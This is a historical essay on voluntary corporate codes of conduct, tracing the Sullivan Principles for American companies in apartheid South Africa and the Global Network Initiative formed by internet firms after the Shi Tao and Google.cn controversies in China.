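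Some companies thought the system expensive and arbitrary. The fee was trivial for a multinational, but according to Huber, several spent more than $100,000 on the paperwork, a heavy cost for a company with a handful of employees in South Africa. Loctite, which made adhesives and fasteners, called its $5,000 fee "low-grade blackmail". The company had received a failing grade in 1982, partly because it paid two partially disabled workers $10 a month less than the wage floor. Loctite said that Weedon visited the plant and agreed with how it had handled the matter, but that the published report did not change.

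Weedon admitted that he could not make the ratings foolproof: "You're comparing apples and potatoes here." Loctite was unlucky, but the wage floor was one of the few requirements that did not depend on anyone's judgement, and exceptions would have made it less useful to outsiders. The secret scoring is harder to defend, because companies could believe that the graders were arbitrary, and campaigners could believe that they were lenient, without any way to check.

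### Leaving the list, and the pressure to join

In 1983 the scheme lost 30 of its 146 signatories, mostly companies that would not pay or report. Weedon said most of those that withdrew had no employees in South Africa. Huber looked them up in Arthur D. Little's own report and found that at least 14 had ten or more employees there.

The penalty for leaving the Sullivan Principles depended on investors, and it was often mild. In June 1983 Harvard held more than $140 million in nine companies that had never signed, had withdrawn, had not reported or had missed the minimum. They included PepsiCo, Raytheon and the insurer American International Group. Harvard kept the shares and announced an "intensive dialogue" with three of the companies. By December 1985, according to Weedon, it held no shares in companies with a failing grade. Studies at the time found that a change of grade had little effect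 on a company's share price.

Head offices still worried, because many investors were adopting similar rules at once. Connecticut had written the principles into law. The pension fund for Ohio's teachers, with assets of $8.6 billion, resolved to use its shareholder votes to press companies to adopt them, according to a survey in the files of the Alaska Legislature. In 1984, 24 states and localities were considering 66 bills on South African investments. A company with a good grade could show it to all these investors and legislators. When the magazine Multinational Monitor surveyed the 50 largest American corporations, most of those in South Africa were quick to mention that they had signed the principles and received a high rating.

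Sullivan did not think voluntary pressure was enough, and in 1981 he asked Congress to make the code compulsory, saying, "Companies have no social conscience; they have balance sheets." By 1984 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to make it compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million. The Reagan administration opposed the bill, and in March 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz urged companies that had not signed the code to do so without delay, hoping to make a law unnecessary. By September only five had joined since the previous year's report. Between 20 and 25 more signed in the months after October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid*. Weedon thought many of them were "feeling the pressure of all the bills introduced in Congress".

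## 1984 to 1994: The code opposes apartheid law, the state responds and companies leave

In late 1984 the signatories faced pressure from events in South Africa as well as from Congress. Black townships across the country were in revolt, and most American news programmes soon carried an item on South Africa. A code about canteens and training courses looked inadequate next to pictures of mass funerals and armoured cars. Thomson, in a history of US policy towards apartheid, gives 149 deaths in political unrest for 1984, 824 for 1985 and 1,298 for 1986.

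### The duty to oppose apartheid law

In July 1984, an advisory group of companies helped Sullivan draft an extra requirement, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985), and the signatories adopted it unanimously on 12 December. Sullivan's own text, the fourth amplification of the code, is dated 8 November 1984. The Christian Science Monitor wrongly dated the addition to 1985, perhaps because that was the first full year in which it applied.

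The newspaper summarised the requirement as a duty to "work to eliminate laws and customs which impede social and political justice". Sullivan's text spells out four duties outside the workplace:

- support the right of black businesses to set up in urban areas;
- influence other companies in South Africa to follow equal-rights standards;
- support black workers' freedom to look for jobs anywhere, and where possible help to house their families near work;
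- support "the ending of all apartheid laws".

The code already asked companies to support ending job reservation and changing the laws that split up migrant workers' families. Those laws directly affected the companies' own employees. The new clause also covered laws unrelated to running a factory, such as the ban on marriage between people of different races.

This was a large change for the companies. Seidman quotes the signatories' board agreeing in 1978 that "We cannot transform the nature of South African society", and that they would have serious problems if they tried, yet six years later the signatories promised to try. Elizabeth Clark, an executive at the drug company Upjohn who helped to draft the clause, thought the "political atmosphere" had probably made it easier to accept. Multinational Monitor, which was hostile to the code, called the clause a new public-relations weapon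 against disinvestment. Both were probably right, because signatories needed a better answer to people who wanted them to leave, and a promise to lobby ministers required much less of them than a promise to promote black managers.

It is hard to find out what companies did to keep the promise, because a private conversation with a minister left nothing for an auditor to check. An Exxon spokesperson cited black unions and the repeal of the mixed-marriage law as signs of progress, but neither is evidence that a signatory's lobbying changed anything. Some firms ignored the most obvious means they had. Seidman notes, for example, that Reader's Digest apparently never considered printing anti-racist material in its magazine, either in addition to paying for schools and ambulances or instead of it.

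The clause also made the code's success depend partly on the government. A company could desegregate a changing room by itself and report this at the end of the year, but only the government could repeal an apartheid law. A company might therefore do everything the clause required without any law being repealed. Before the clause, a signatory could tell South African officials that it was merely running a fair workplace. Now it had publicly joined a campaign against the government's central policy, and anyone could see whether the campaign was working.

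### Two South African laws on information and security

South Africa already had two laws that might have been used against the code. The older, the *Protection of Businesses Act* (1978), was a blocking statute, a law that stops people from cooperating with legal proceedings abroad. Without permission from the Minister of Economic Affairs, nobody could "furnish any information as to any business" to comply with a foreign order, direction or letter of request (a court's formal request to another country for evidence). The maximum penalty was a fine of 2,000 rand and two years in prison. The Act also stopped South African courts from enforcing many foreign judgments about trade unless the minister agreed.

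The Act's ban on giving information applied only to orders made "in connection with any civil proceedings". Read literally, it did not cover a company's answers to the code's annual questionnaire, because these involved no order and no lawsuit. A later version of the Act extended the ban to "any other request" from abroad but kept the link to civil proceedings. In 1984 the South African government added a rule against enforcing foreign awards of punitive damages, which also suggests that its main worry was foreign lawsuits.

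The Act was a more serious obstacle for anyone seeking information that a company wanted to withhold. Polaroid's distributor had used a drugstore's invoices to hide its sales to the passbook office. If an American court had ordered such a firm to produce its books in a civil case, the firm could have answered that complying was a crime under South African law.

The second law was the South African government's *National Key Points Act* (1980), passed around the time of a sabotage attack on the SASOL oil refinery. It worked as follows:

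1. The Minister of Defence could declare any place a "National Key Point" if its loss or disruption might harm the country, or if he thought it in the public interest.
2. The owner then had to secure the site to the minister's satisfaction. The Act counted anyone who controlled or managed the site as an owner, so a local plant manager could be personally liable.
3. If the owner did too little, the minister could order specific measures by a deadline. An owner who failed to take them without reasonable cause faced a fine of 20,000 rand and five years in prison.
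4. The minister could make rules on the appointment of guards and on their powers to search, arrest and use firearms.
5. Anyone who revealed the site's security measures, or an "incident" there, faced a fine of 10,000 rand and three years in prison. There were exceptions for people with official permission or a legal duty to speak, and for disclosures that someone's job or the protection of the site strictly required.

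Most of what companies reported under the code, such as wages, training and canteens, had nothing to do with site security. But the definition of an incident included any event related to "subversion", so a manager who told outsiders about a strike might be committing a crime if officials described the strike as subversive. The Act could therefore have discouraged companies from reporting on labour disputes, although its wording did not forbid it.

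The duty to secure the site raised a bigger problem, because a manager might face prison in South Africa for refusing or put the company in breach of American law by obeying. Multinational Monitor's *South Africa's Call to Arms* (1980) reported that Firestone and Exxon had confirmed they were designated. The South African army was looking into setting up "Industrial Commandos" at such sites. The US State Department, "gravely concerned", was studying whether American subsidiaries could take part without breaking the ban on military support for South Africa. Sullivan's code offered no guidance. Firestone held a category II grade for its workplace record, but investors could learn nothing from that grade about the company's arrangements with the army.

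### Why the government tolerated the code

For much of its life, the code suited the South African government reasonably well. Webb (2020) found in *Beyond Desegregation* that Foreign Minister Pik Botha accepted the principles and campaigned for parliament on a promise to abolish "petty apartheid", the everyday segregation of facilities. Wiehahn, whose commission reviewed the labour laws, wanted companies to apply the code vigorously even if they had to break "the petty and outdated apartheid laws".

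The government had its own reasons for changing the workplace. Manufacturers were short of skilled workers, and officials wanted a stable workforce and less criticism from abroad. Webb notes that the Wiehahn commission recommended opening apprenticeships to black workers and leaving it to employers and employees whether to keep separate facilities. A signatory that took down its "whites only" signs was acting in line with official policy and did not threaten white control of the vote, the land or the police.

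The government was less welcoming once Sullivan began threatening to call for companies to leave. At some point in the two years after May 1985, it refused him a visitor's visa. The refusal was mild compared with the prison terms in the Key Points Act, and it affected Sullivan rather than the companies.

### Sullivan's deadline

"I'm not here to keep American companies in South Africa", Sullivan said in 1983. In a letter to a congressman in April 1985, he wrote that for six years he had favoured banning new investment, bank loans to the government and sales of the Krugerrand, South Africa's gold coin. He asked Congress to make the enlarged code compulsory for every American company in South Africa, with penalties that included the loss of US government contracts. He also wanted it to bind foreign companies that did business in both countries, so that the rules would not apply only to American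 firms.

In May 1985 Sullivan gave South Africa two years to end apartheid and said that if it failed, he would urge every American firm to leave. Seidman writes that he was following the lead of Bishop Desmond Tutu, the South African church leader. Nothing in the code obliged signatories to leave when Sullivan told them to, so the South African government could reasonably expect that many would ignore him.

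The government made some concessions in those two years, including repealing the pass laws, but black South Africans still could not vote for the national parliament. The government also declared a second state of emergency. Thomson reports 8,387 political detentions in 1985 and 21,150 in 1986.

Sullivan kept his word in 1987, withdrawing his support from the code and calling on American companies to leave South Africa. By then he thought their presence could only look like support for the regime, however well they treated their workers. Opponents of the code had argued this from the beginning, but Sullivan had spent ten years trying the code and had the companies' own reports to judge it by.

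The companies that wanted to stay now talked about their moral responsibilities. Marzullo of Mobil wrote that "Corporate presence is better than corporate absence" and that signatories had begun to change white South Africans' attitudes. A General Motors spokesman called it "imperative" for American companies to remain, in an essay published as General Motors was selling its subsidiary. Gavin Relly, who chaired South Africa's largest mining group, had complained in 1986 that American firms were taking "the easy option of withdrawal" after decades of good profits.

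Relly's complaint has some force, since companies were leaving just as business turned bad. Marzullo's claim about white attitudes is harder to credit, because nobody had measured whether signatories changed them. The code continued without its founder until 1994. Oliver Williams, a business ethicist who joined its board after Sullivan left, said the programme lost funding, independence and visibility until it hardly mattered in either country.

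### Congress makes the code compulsory

In 1985 the House of Representatives backed a bill to make the Sullivan Principles compulsory for American companies with more than 25 employees in South Africa. A similar bill was moving through the Senate. On 9 September, five hours before the Senate was due to decide, President Reagan signed an executive order with weaker sanctions. The order denied US government trade assistance to companies that did not implement the principles. This satisfied most members of Congress for the time being, and they dropped the bill.

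Congress returned to sanctions in 1986 as the violence continued. The House voted to force American companies out of South Africa, but the Senate rejected this and passed a narrower bill by 84 votes to 14. Reagan vetoed it. Congress overrode him by 313 votes to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate, and the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act became law in October. It was the first time Congress had overridden a foreign policy veto since 1973.

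The Act kept the penalty from Reagan's order, under which American companies in South Africa lost trade assistance if they did not follow the workplace standards. This was far milder than the fines and jail terms in the bill that Sullivan had supported in 1984. A company that never asked for the government's help with trade had little to lose by ignoring the code. Managers probably cared more about other parts of the Act, which banned new investment except in black-owned businesses and ended a 1946 treaty that had protected companies from paying tax twice on profits made in South Africa.

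Companies and their allies had been arguing against compulsion for years. Huber collected the main objections in 1984:

- General Motors said that the principles were more impressive because they were voluntary, and that South Africa would see a compulsory version as American law reaching into its territory.
- William Broderick of Ford called the proposed enforcement system "a bureaucratic monstrosity".
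- Senator Orrin Hatch said that five of the principles, once in law, would conflict with federal labour law because they asked more of companies than Congress required at home.
- Marzullo said that the bill's supporters would hurt the people they wanted to help.

The last and most serious objection was about jobs. Huber predicted that red tape and a ban on new investment would make the companies uncompetitive and eventually drive them out, and that tens of thousands of black workers would lose their jobs. Signatories employed about 66,000 people in South Africa in 1984, and other American companies about 33,000. But most of Huber's argument was about the investment ban. A car factory that could not buy new machinery might well close in time, but it was very unlikely to close because it had to pay a minimum wage and file a report. By 1985, South Africa's non-racial union movement also supported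 full withdrawal. Its leaders understood that their own members would lose jobs and thought ending apartheid was worth it.

The point about voluntariness is weaker, because many companies had signed under pressure from pension funds, universities and the State Department. But General Motors had identified a real difficulty about territory. The voluntary code avoided the Protection of Businesses Act because it involved no court. If the US government had sued a company to make it report on its South African plant, the company might have needed a minister's permission to comply. A penalty that officials could impose without going to court, such as withholding trade assistance, made such a clash less likely.

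### How companies left

Thomson's figures show how closely the exits followed the unrest and the campaign in America:

| Year | US companies leaving | US states and cities divesting | US colleges divesting | Deaths in unrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 149 |
| 1985 | 36 | 13 | 52 | 824 |
| 1986 | 53 | 39 | 42 | 1,298 |
| 1987 | 56 | 21 | 3 | 661 |
| 1988 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 237 |

In this table, "divest" means to sell shares in companies connected with South Africa. The company exits total 179 over five years. Seidman puts the number at between 188 and 250 by late 1986, while Thomson counts 97 by then. The lower count is more believable because Seidman also writes that only 250 American companies were in the country in 1985, so the top of her range would leave almost none to exit in 1987 and 1988.

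Thomson attributes the departures largely to the 1986 Act. That may be true of 1987, when companies faced the investment ban and the loss of the tax treaty, but 44 companies had left before 1986 began. Companies also left for financial reasons, as South Africa's currency fell and inflation rose steeply after 1984. British anti-apartheid campaigners later told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that international investors had stayed while business was profitable and began to "scale down" only when it no longer was, according to the report text published by the broadcaster SABC. Many head offices also talked about the "hassle factor", the time executives spent on protests, shareholder resolutions and questionnaires for the sake of a small subsidiary.

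The most famous exits came in the autumn of 1986. Within four days, General Motors, IBM and Warner Communications announced that they were selling their South African operations, and Honeywell privately confirmed that it was doing the same, according to Time's *South Africa Pullout Parade*. The new Act did not require these sales, since it left existing investments alone.

When companies left, their operations usually continued under new owners. General Motors sold its operation to a group led by local managers, who renamed it Delta and went on building cars under licence. IBM sold to a new company set up for the benefit of its South African employees, with a contract to keep supplying IBM products. Both firms could truthfully say they no longer owned a business in South Africa, but customers there could still buy their products. Kodak, by contrast, also stopped supplying its products. The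 1986 Act banned computer sales to government offices that enforced apartheid, but not ordinary sales to private customers.

When a company sold its South African business, the buyer did not have to keep the seller's promises. Weedon, the head of the grading scheme, told of a manager who had raised his company from the bottom grade to the top one. The next day, his American parent company announced that it had sold the business to a South African conglomerate. The buyers told him to stop running it "as a charitable institution" and to drop what he had started under the principles. Weedon had an interest in the scheme's survival, but his story is plausible because Sullivan's principles contained no rule about how a signatory should leave. A company could satisfy campaigners at home by selling to a buyer that had never signed the principles. The Norwegian phone company Telenor faced a similar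 problem when it sold its business in Myanmar.

Other foreign investors stayed. The same campaigners told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that some had formed partnerships with South African state companies, "reduced their profile" and given up any pretence of independence from the apartheid state's economic plans.

### Evidence on the effects

The code's own figures show more black, "coloured" and Asian supervisors, but Seidman found no evidence that signatories narrowed the gap between average black and white wages. Training programmes also did little to change who held which jobs, partly because South Africa was in recession for much of the period and companies were hiring few people. The figures can't show how much of the increase in supervisors from these groups was due to the code, because employers that had not signed also needed skilled black workers and labour law was changing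 for everyone.

The best-known study of divestment is Teoh, Welch and Wazzan's *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*. It includes an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with its expected movement given the rest of the market. If investors thought a new sanctions law would cost a company a lot of money, its shares should have fallen unusually far when the news came out. The economists chose ten important political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

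"The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets ..." found that political pressure and companies' own decisions to leave had little discernible effect on the share prices of American banks and corporations with South African business, or on South Africa's financial markets. It also found weak evidence that institutions such as pension funds bought more of a company's shares after it left.

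Their main explanation is that South Africa was a very small part of these companies' business. If a company with 1 per cent of its value there had to sell that part at half price, it would lose half of 1 per cent of its total value, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movement in its share price. The economists also suggest, in a passage quoted in NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries".

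This is good evidence that divestment did not work by making companies poorer, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect. An event study can miss an effect if investors expected the news, and it does not measure embarrassment or demands on executives' time. A subsidiary too small to affect the share price was also small enough to give up, which may be why so many companies left under pressure that barely changed their market value.

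In the summer of 1985, a large share of South Africa's short-term foreign debt came due at once. Chase Manhattan refused to renew its loans, and other American banks followed. The rand plunged as a result, and the Johannesburg stock exchange lost 11 billion rand in value in August alone. Sullivan and many others had been calling for an end to bank lending for years, but Thomson attributes the decision mainly to the lenders' doubts that South Africa could keep borrowing at that rate. American direct investment in the country fell from $2.6 billion before the uprising to $900 million by 1992.

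## 2004 to 2010: Chinese demands and the founding of the Global Network Initiative

The Sullivan Principles ended in 1994. Ten years later, American internet companies in China faced much more specific demands. Officials asked them for particular people's emails and expected them to hide particular pages. Yahoo, Microsoft and Google all complied with some of these demands, and the resulting scandals led them to write a code together.

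### Yahoo and Shi Tao

On 20 April 2004 Shi Tao, an editor at a business newspaper in Changsha, took notes while a superior summarised a classified order addressed to the media. The order was about preventing unrest around the anniversary of the 1989 crackdown on protesters. That night he sent his notes from a Yahoo China account to the editor of a pro-democracy website in New York.

According to *Shi Tao, Yahoo!, and the lessons for corporate social responsibility* (MacKinnon, 2007), the Beijing State Security Bureau gave Yahoo's Beijing office a written notice two days after the email. The bureau asked for the account's registration details, login times and internet addresses, and for relevant emails since 22 February. The staff complied the same day. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi Tao to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. Its verdict cited Yahoo's data, which linked the account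 to his newspaper's office.

The campaign group Reporters Without Borders published the verdict that September. By the following spring, court documents had shown that Yahoo also supplied data on three other dissidents, who were imprisoned in 2003. Yahoo replied that it had to obey Chinese law. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner later consulted experts on that law and agreed that the Beijing staff could have been arrested for refusing.

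Yahoo had more choice earlier, when it decided to keep its Chinese users' email on servers in mainland China. Microsoft kept its Hotmail accounts abroad, partly to avoid being in Yahoo's position. People in the industry told MacKinnon that Microsoft had refused Chinese requests for Hotmail data because the data lay outside China's jurisdiction. Keeping the accounts abroad hurt Microsoft's business, since Chinese users sometimes had trouble reaching them.

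In 2002 Yahoo had also signed a very different voluntary code, the Public Pledge on Self-discipline for the Chinese Internet Industry. Signatories promised not to spread "pernicious information" that might threaten state security or social stability. A quasi-official industry association ran the pledge. According to Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China*, Yahoo said the pledge added nothing to existing law, but Microsoft and Google, which entered China later, did not sign it.

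### Google's search engine and Microsoft's blogs

In January 2006 Google opened Google.cn, a search engine that left out results the Chinese government objected to. Google argued that its uncensored site worked badly for people in China because sensitive results caused access problems. It kept its email and blogging services out of the country until it could protect users' data there.

Search companies in China kept their own lists of thousands of words and web addresses to filter out. In August 2006 Human Rights Watch searched for Dongzhou, a village where police had fired on demonstrators. Yahoo's international site returned 371,000 results, and most of those on the first three pages were about the shootings. Yahoo China returned 106,000, and none of those on the first three pages mentioned the shootings. In wider tests, Human Rights Watch (2006) found that Google.cn and Microsoft's search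 engine gave access to more information than Chinese competitors did, while Yahoo China was at least as restrictive as its Chinese rival Baidu. Google was also the most open with users about the censorship.

On 30 December 2005 Microsoft deleted the blog of Zhao Jing from its blogging service, MSN Spaces. Zhao, who wrote as Michael Anti, had called for a boycott of a newspaper whose editors the authorities had dismissed. Chinese officials had requested the deletion through a Shanghai affiliate, but it made the blog unavailable to readers everywhere, including in the United States.

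Microsoft then adopted three rules, which Krumholtz (2006) described on the company's behalf in *Congressional Testimony*. It would remove a blog only if it received a legally binding government notice or the blog violated Microsoft's terms of use. It would block the blog only in the country that gave the order, and it would tell users that a government restriction was the reason.

Some evidence suggests that these rules helped. In 2006 the sister of a detained filmmaker and the wife of an AIDS activist wrote about their relatives' treatment on MSN Spaces, and both blogs stayed up. Human Rights Watch thought the blogs' subjects were at least as sensitive as Zhao's. Other Chinese bloggers still reported losing their pages, and nobody outside the company could tell whether officials had asked for the removals.

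### The 2006 hearing and the Global Online Freedom Act

On 15 February 2006, Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and the network equipment maker Cisco testified before two House subcommittees (House Committee on International Relations, *The Internet in China*, 2006). Christopher Smith, the New Jersey Republican who chaired the hearing, asked whether a company should have told the secret police where Anne Frank was hiding to comply with local law. He named the Sullivan Principles as a success, said he would welcome a similar code for companies in China and other repressive countries, and announced a bill.

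Michael Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, told Smith that American companies had a choice: "Comply with Chinese laws or leave." He also testified that Yahoo China had not known the nature of the investigation into Shi Tao. In July 2007 a copy of the police notice surfaced, which described the case as one of passing state secrets abroad. Congress called Callahan back that November. He blamed poor internal communication, as a lawyer in Hong Kong had not sent headquarters a full translation. At the same hearing Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi Tao's mother. Yahoo soon settled a lawsuit brought by her and the wife of another prisoner.

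Smith's bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, came out the day after the 2006 hearing. The first version would have banned American companies from storing user data in China. The provisions of the 2007 version included these:

- In any country that the president listed as restricting the internet, companies could not give officials data identifying a user, except for law enforcement purposes that the US Justice Department accepted as legitimate.
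- People harmed by such a disclosure could sue in American courts.
- Companies had to report the terms they filtered to a new office in the State Department.
- Companies that broke the rules faced civil penalties of up to $2 million.

Fourteen human rights organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, endorsed the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, did not endorse it, objecting that the first version would turn companies into informers for the US government and put Chinese users' data in American hands. MacKinnon doubted that the Justice Department would be a credible judge of other countries' policing, given its reputation on torture. The law professors Jonathan Zittrain and John Palfrey thought the threat of the law might do more good than the law itself.

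The bill never became law, but Congress kept returning to it. Reuters Events lists possible legislation among the companies' reasons for adopting a code, along with damage to their reputations and loss of users' trust. Legislation cannot have been the original reason, because the companies had started looking for help three months before Smith introduced his bill.

### The negotiation

In November 2005 a group of internet companies asked Harvard's Berkman Center and BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, to study the risks to their users' rights. BSR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, then ran the talks on the Global Network Initiative. In BSR's *What Does the Global Network Initiative Tell Us* (2010), Dunstan Allison Hope, who helped lead the talks, counts 22 in-person meetings up to mid-2010.

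The talks became public in January 2007. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Vodafone and the Swedish operator TeliaSonera were meeting with human rights groups, ethical investment funds and universities. Amnesty International joined on the understanding that it would continue to campaign against companies that colluded with governments and to support legislation in the United States.

Several participants left before the end. Amnesty withdrew after seeing the final draft, which it considered too weak. Reporters Without Borders withdrew after taking part for almost two years (*Why Reporters Without Borders does not support the Global Principles*, 2008). Vodafone, France Telecom and the Norwegian operator Telenor also dropped out.

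The Global Network Initiative (GNI) published its principles on 29 October 2008, shortly after the story leaked to the San Francisco Chronicle. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the founding companies. Human Rights Watch, Human Rights in China, the Committee to Protect Journalists and EFF joined them, as did investors such as Calvert and Domini. This group was much broader than the one behind the Sullivan Principles, which company executives had negotiated with Sullivan. Critics had helped write GNI's code and got seats on the board that would govern it.

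### What a member does when a demand arrives

Under the Global Network Initiative's *Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy*, companies promise to "respect and protect" their users' rights when a government demand conflicts with international standards. On censorship, the text commits them to "seeking to avoid or minimize" its impact. The practical steps are in the guidelines, which the Global Network Initiative has revised since 2008. In their current form they work roughly like this:

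1. Before any demand comes in, the company writes a procedure for handling demands and puts a suitably senior manager in charge of it. It also assesses the risks of collecting and storing personal data in each country.
2. When officials make a demand, the company asks for a signed, written order that gives the legal basis.
3. It reads the order narrowly. It also takes a narrow view of the authority's jurisdiction, for instance by complying only for users in that country.
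4. If the order looks unlawful, too broad or contrary to human rights standards, the company can ask for changes, seek outside help or go to court. The original text already said, as FindLaw quotes it, that challenging every demand was "neither practical nor desirable".
5. It tells users. If it has blocked something, it gives prompt and prominent notice of the reason and of the authority responsible. For personal data, it publishes its policy on government demands.
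6. It records the demand and documents its procedures well enough for outsiders to review them later.

The duty to tell users protects people under surveillance much less than it protects people whose posts have disappeared. The guidelines require a company to tell users when it blocks content, but not when it gives their emails to the police.

The code would probably not have saved Shi Tao once the police notice arrived. The notice was in writing and named the investigation, and similar notices cited an article of China's criminal procedure law. A careful company might have handed over fewer emails, and its senior managers would have known what the case was about. But a Chinese court was very unlikely to overrule the State Security Bureau.

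The first step might have helped him, because a company that studied the risks of storing email in China could have decided to store it elsewhere. Yahoo did this after joining GNI, when it opened a Vietnamese-language service and kept the data in Singapore, out of reach of Vietnam's government. In 2009 Google switched off video uploads and comments on the South Korean version of YouTube, after a new law required it to collect users' real names and hand them to officials on request. It pointed Korean users to YouTube's international versions.

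GNI's code was weakest where a member worked through a partner. Members must follow the principles wherever they have "operational control", meaning the power to direct another business's management and policies. Elsewhere they need only use "best efforts" to persuade the partner to follow them. In 2005 Yahoo had merged its Chinese business, including the email service that Shi Tao used, into Alibaba, a Chinese company, and bought a 40 per cent stake in it. Yahoo held one of Alibaba's four board seats and said it had no day-to-day control. Asked about the Shi Tao case, Alibaba's chief executive, Jack Ma, told the Financial Times, "I would do the same thing". Polaroid's promise had failed in a similar way, through a distributor it did not own, although Alibaba was open about what it would do.

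### Why the founders chose process commitments

The companies mainly argued that no government lets a business decide which laws to obey. Krumholtz told Congress that a company that refused official orders risked losing its licence and having its staff prosecuted. Almost everyone wants companies to help the police find a kidnapper, even in an authoritarian state, but the police may not say whether a suspect is a kidnapper or a dissident. If companies refused only political cases, local employees with no training in human rights law would have to guess which cases were political.

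The founders also wanted a code that would work worldwide. Thailand had pressed Google to block videos, and American telecoms companies had secretly helped their own government collect data. A list of forbidden countries would have missed such cases, and someone would have had to compile it. Process commitments could apply everywhere, and they also suited the companies. Yahoo's board told shareholders in 2007 that "highly prescriptive standards" would be imprudent.

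Human rights groups had proposed much stricter rules. In January 2006 Reporters Without Borders suggested no American company should host email in a repressive country. Amnesty wanted companies to use up every legal appeal before obeying an order that affected human rights, and to publish the words they filtered. GNI's members may choose which orders to contest, so its code is much weaker than Amnesty wanted. The remaining campaigners thought users would lose more if the companies left. Leslie Harris of the Center for Democracy and Technology said they were not asking companies "to just pack up and leave", but to be open with users and resist censorship.

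MacKinnon, who had helped draft the code, acknowledged at its launch that it did not commit companies to break local laws or to leave a market at any set point. In *The Global Network Initiative* (CircleID, 2008), she wrote that the initiative still had to prove it was more than a "fig leaf", which would depend on rigorous outside evaluation. GNI planned to begin independent assessments in 2011.

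The founders had a good case against promising to refuse lawful orders, but they could still have set other firm limits. A company can decide where to put its servers before any official makes a demand, and it usually breaks no law by keeping them abroad. Microsoft and Google were already keeping Chinese users' email out of China. In 2007, New York City's pension funds asked Yahoo's shareholders to make this a rule, as part of a wider resolution on censorship that won 15.2 per cent of the vote. GNI could have made it a condition of membership, although Yahoo would then have had to deal with the service it had passed to Alibaba. Instead, GNI required members to assess the risk and decide for themselves where to keep user data.

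### Google stops censoring its Chinese search engine

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it was no longer willing to censor Google.cn. It had discovered a cyberattack from China in which intruders stole some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google said it would discuss an unfiltered search engine with the Chinese government, and accepted that it might have to close its site and offices there. The talks failed, and on 22 March it began sending Google.cn's visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site, though China's filters could still block sensitive searches for people on the mainland.

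Google had about a third of the Chinese search market, well behind Baidu, and lost most of that share over the following years. China brought in only a small part of its revenue, so Google could bear the immediate loss. The greater loss was its position in what was already the world's largest internet market by number of users. Google kept engineers and advertising staff in China and later worked on a new censored search engine for the country.

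No major rival followed Google. Microsoft continued to run a censored search engine in China. Yahoo publicly supported Google, but Alibaba, which controlled Yahoo China, criticised Yahoo's statement and carried on as before. Baidu gained many of Google's users. Chinese people therefore gained no uncensored search engine inside the country, though Google no longer did the censoring itself.

The code had little to do with Google's decision. Google had censored its results for more than a year as a GNI member, which the principles allowed if it kept the censorship narrow and told users about it. The principles did not require Google to stop in 2010, and Microsoft broke no promise by staying. Members had until October 2010 to set up their internal procedures, so no assessor had yet examined any of them. GNI may have made Google's managers think harder about Chinese users' rights, but the cyberattack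 is a much better explanation for the timing. If the members had all pledged to refuse political censorship, Google's withdrawal would have put immediate pressure on Microsoft, but Microsoft probably would not have signed such a code.

### Companies that stayed out

Ten months after the launch, GNI had no new member companies, no office and no director. Alexis Krajeski of F&C Management, an investment firm that belonged to GNI, told Reuters Events that many companies outside the United States saw GNI as an American initiative about China. Observers also said that the principles were written for websites and did not suit phone networks and equipment makers well. Vodafone said it would write its own policy on helping law enforcement and work with other telecoms companies on a common approach.

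By October 2013 GNI had seven corporate members, according to EFF (2013): Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and three much smaller firms. A membership list GNI published around 2020 includes Vodafone, Telenor and France Telecom (by then Orange). Apple, Amazon, Twitter and Cisco are on neither list. Cisco's absence is the most striking, because it had testified alongside the three founders in 2006. That year a human rights resolution also won 29 per cent of its shareholders' votes, up from 11 per cent for a similar one in 2005.

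Companies outside GNI sometimes resisted state demands with help from other groups. In May 2009 China told computer makers to include Green Dam, a program that blocked websites, with every machine they sold there. Hewlett-Packard and Dell, two of the largest sellers, were not GNI members. American, European and Japanese business groups objected, as did a large part of the Chinese public, and the government postponed the plan. The order covered every manufacturer, so no company could win business from the others by obeying it.

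## 2011 to 2026: How the Global Network Initiative assesses its members

MacKinnon thought the credibility of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) would depend on outside checks, and the first full results of those checks came in January 2014. GNI has completed four assessment cycles and part of a fifth, and it has never announced that a company failed.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A new member assesses itself after one year and presents the results to GNI's board. After that, an outside assessor examines it every two to three years. GNI published the rules for the current cycle in its *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024). GNI accredits and trains organisations that know both human rights and auditing, and each company picks one, negotiates the fee and pays it. In the 2021/2022 cycle, the eleven companies under review used six of the eleven accredited assessors, according to GNI's *The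 GNI Principles at Work* (2023).

An assessor that wants more of this work has a reason to go easy on its clients, as Arthur D. Little did when it graded the Sullivan signatories who paid it. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has some safeguards against this. Its *Assessment FAQ* mentions a gifts policy and a disclosure form, and bars assessors for twelve months from taking a job with the company or doing other GNI-related work for it. The next assessment is at least two years away, so the ban does not stop a company from rehiring an assessor it liked. A stronger safeguard is that the assessor only gathers evidence, which GNI's members then evaluate.

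### The questions and the cases

The assessment has two parts. The first, the process review, is a long questionnaire about the company's systems, including how it trains staff, how it studies the risks of entering a country, and what it tells users about government demands. Most answers are short. The suggested limit is 50 words on how the company's board oversees the work and 500 on how the company responds to government demands. The company ticks a box for yes or no to show whether it has procedures for challenging demands in court.

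The second part consists of case studies, usually eight, which show how the procedures worked in practice. The Global Network Initiative suggests four cases about specific government demands, split between free expression and privacy, and at least two about the company's own study of risks. The parties choose them as follows:

1. GNI's campaigners, academics and investors write general guidance, and usually a list of cases they want examined at each company.
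2. The company proposes cases of its own.
3. The assessor compares the two lists and can add ideas.
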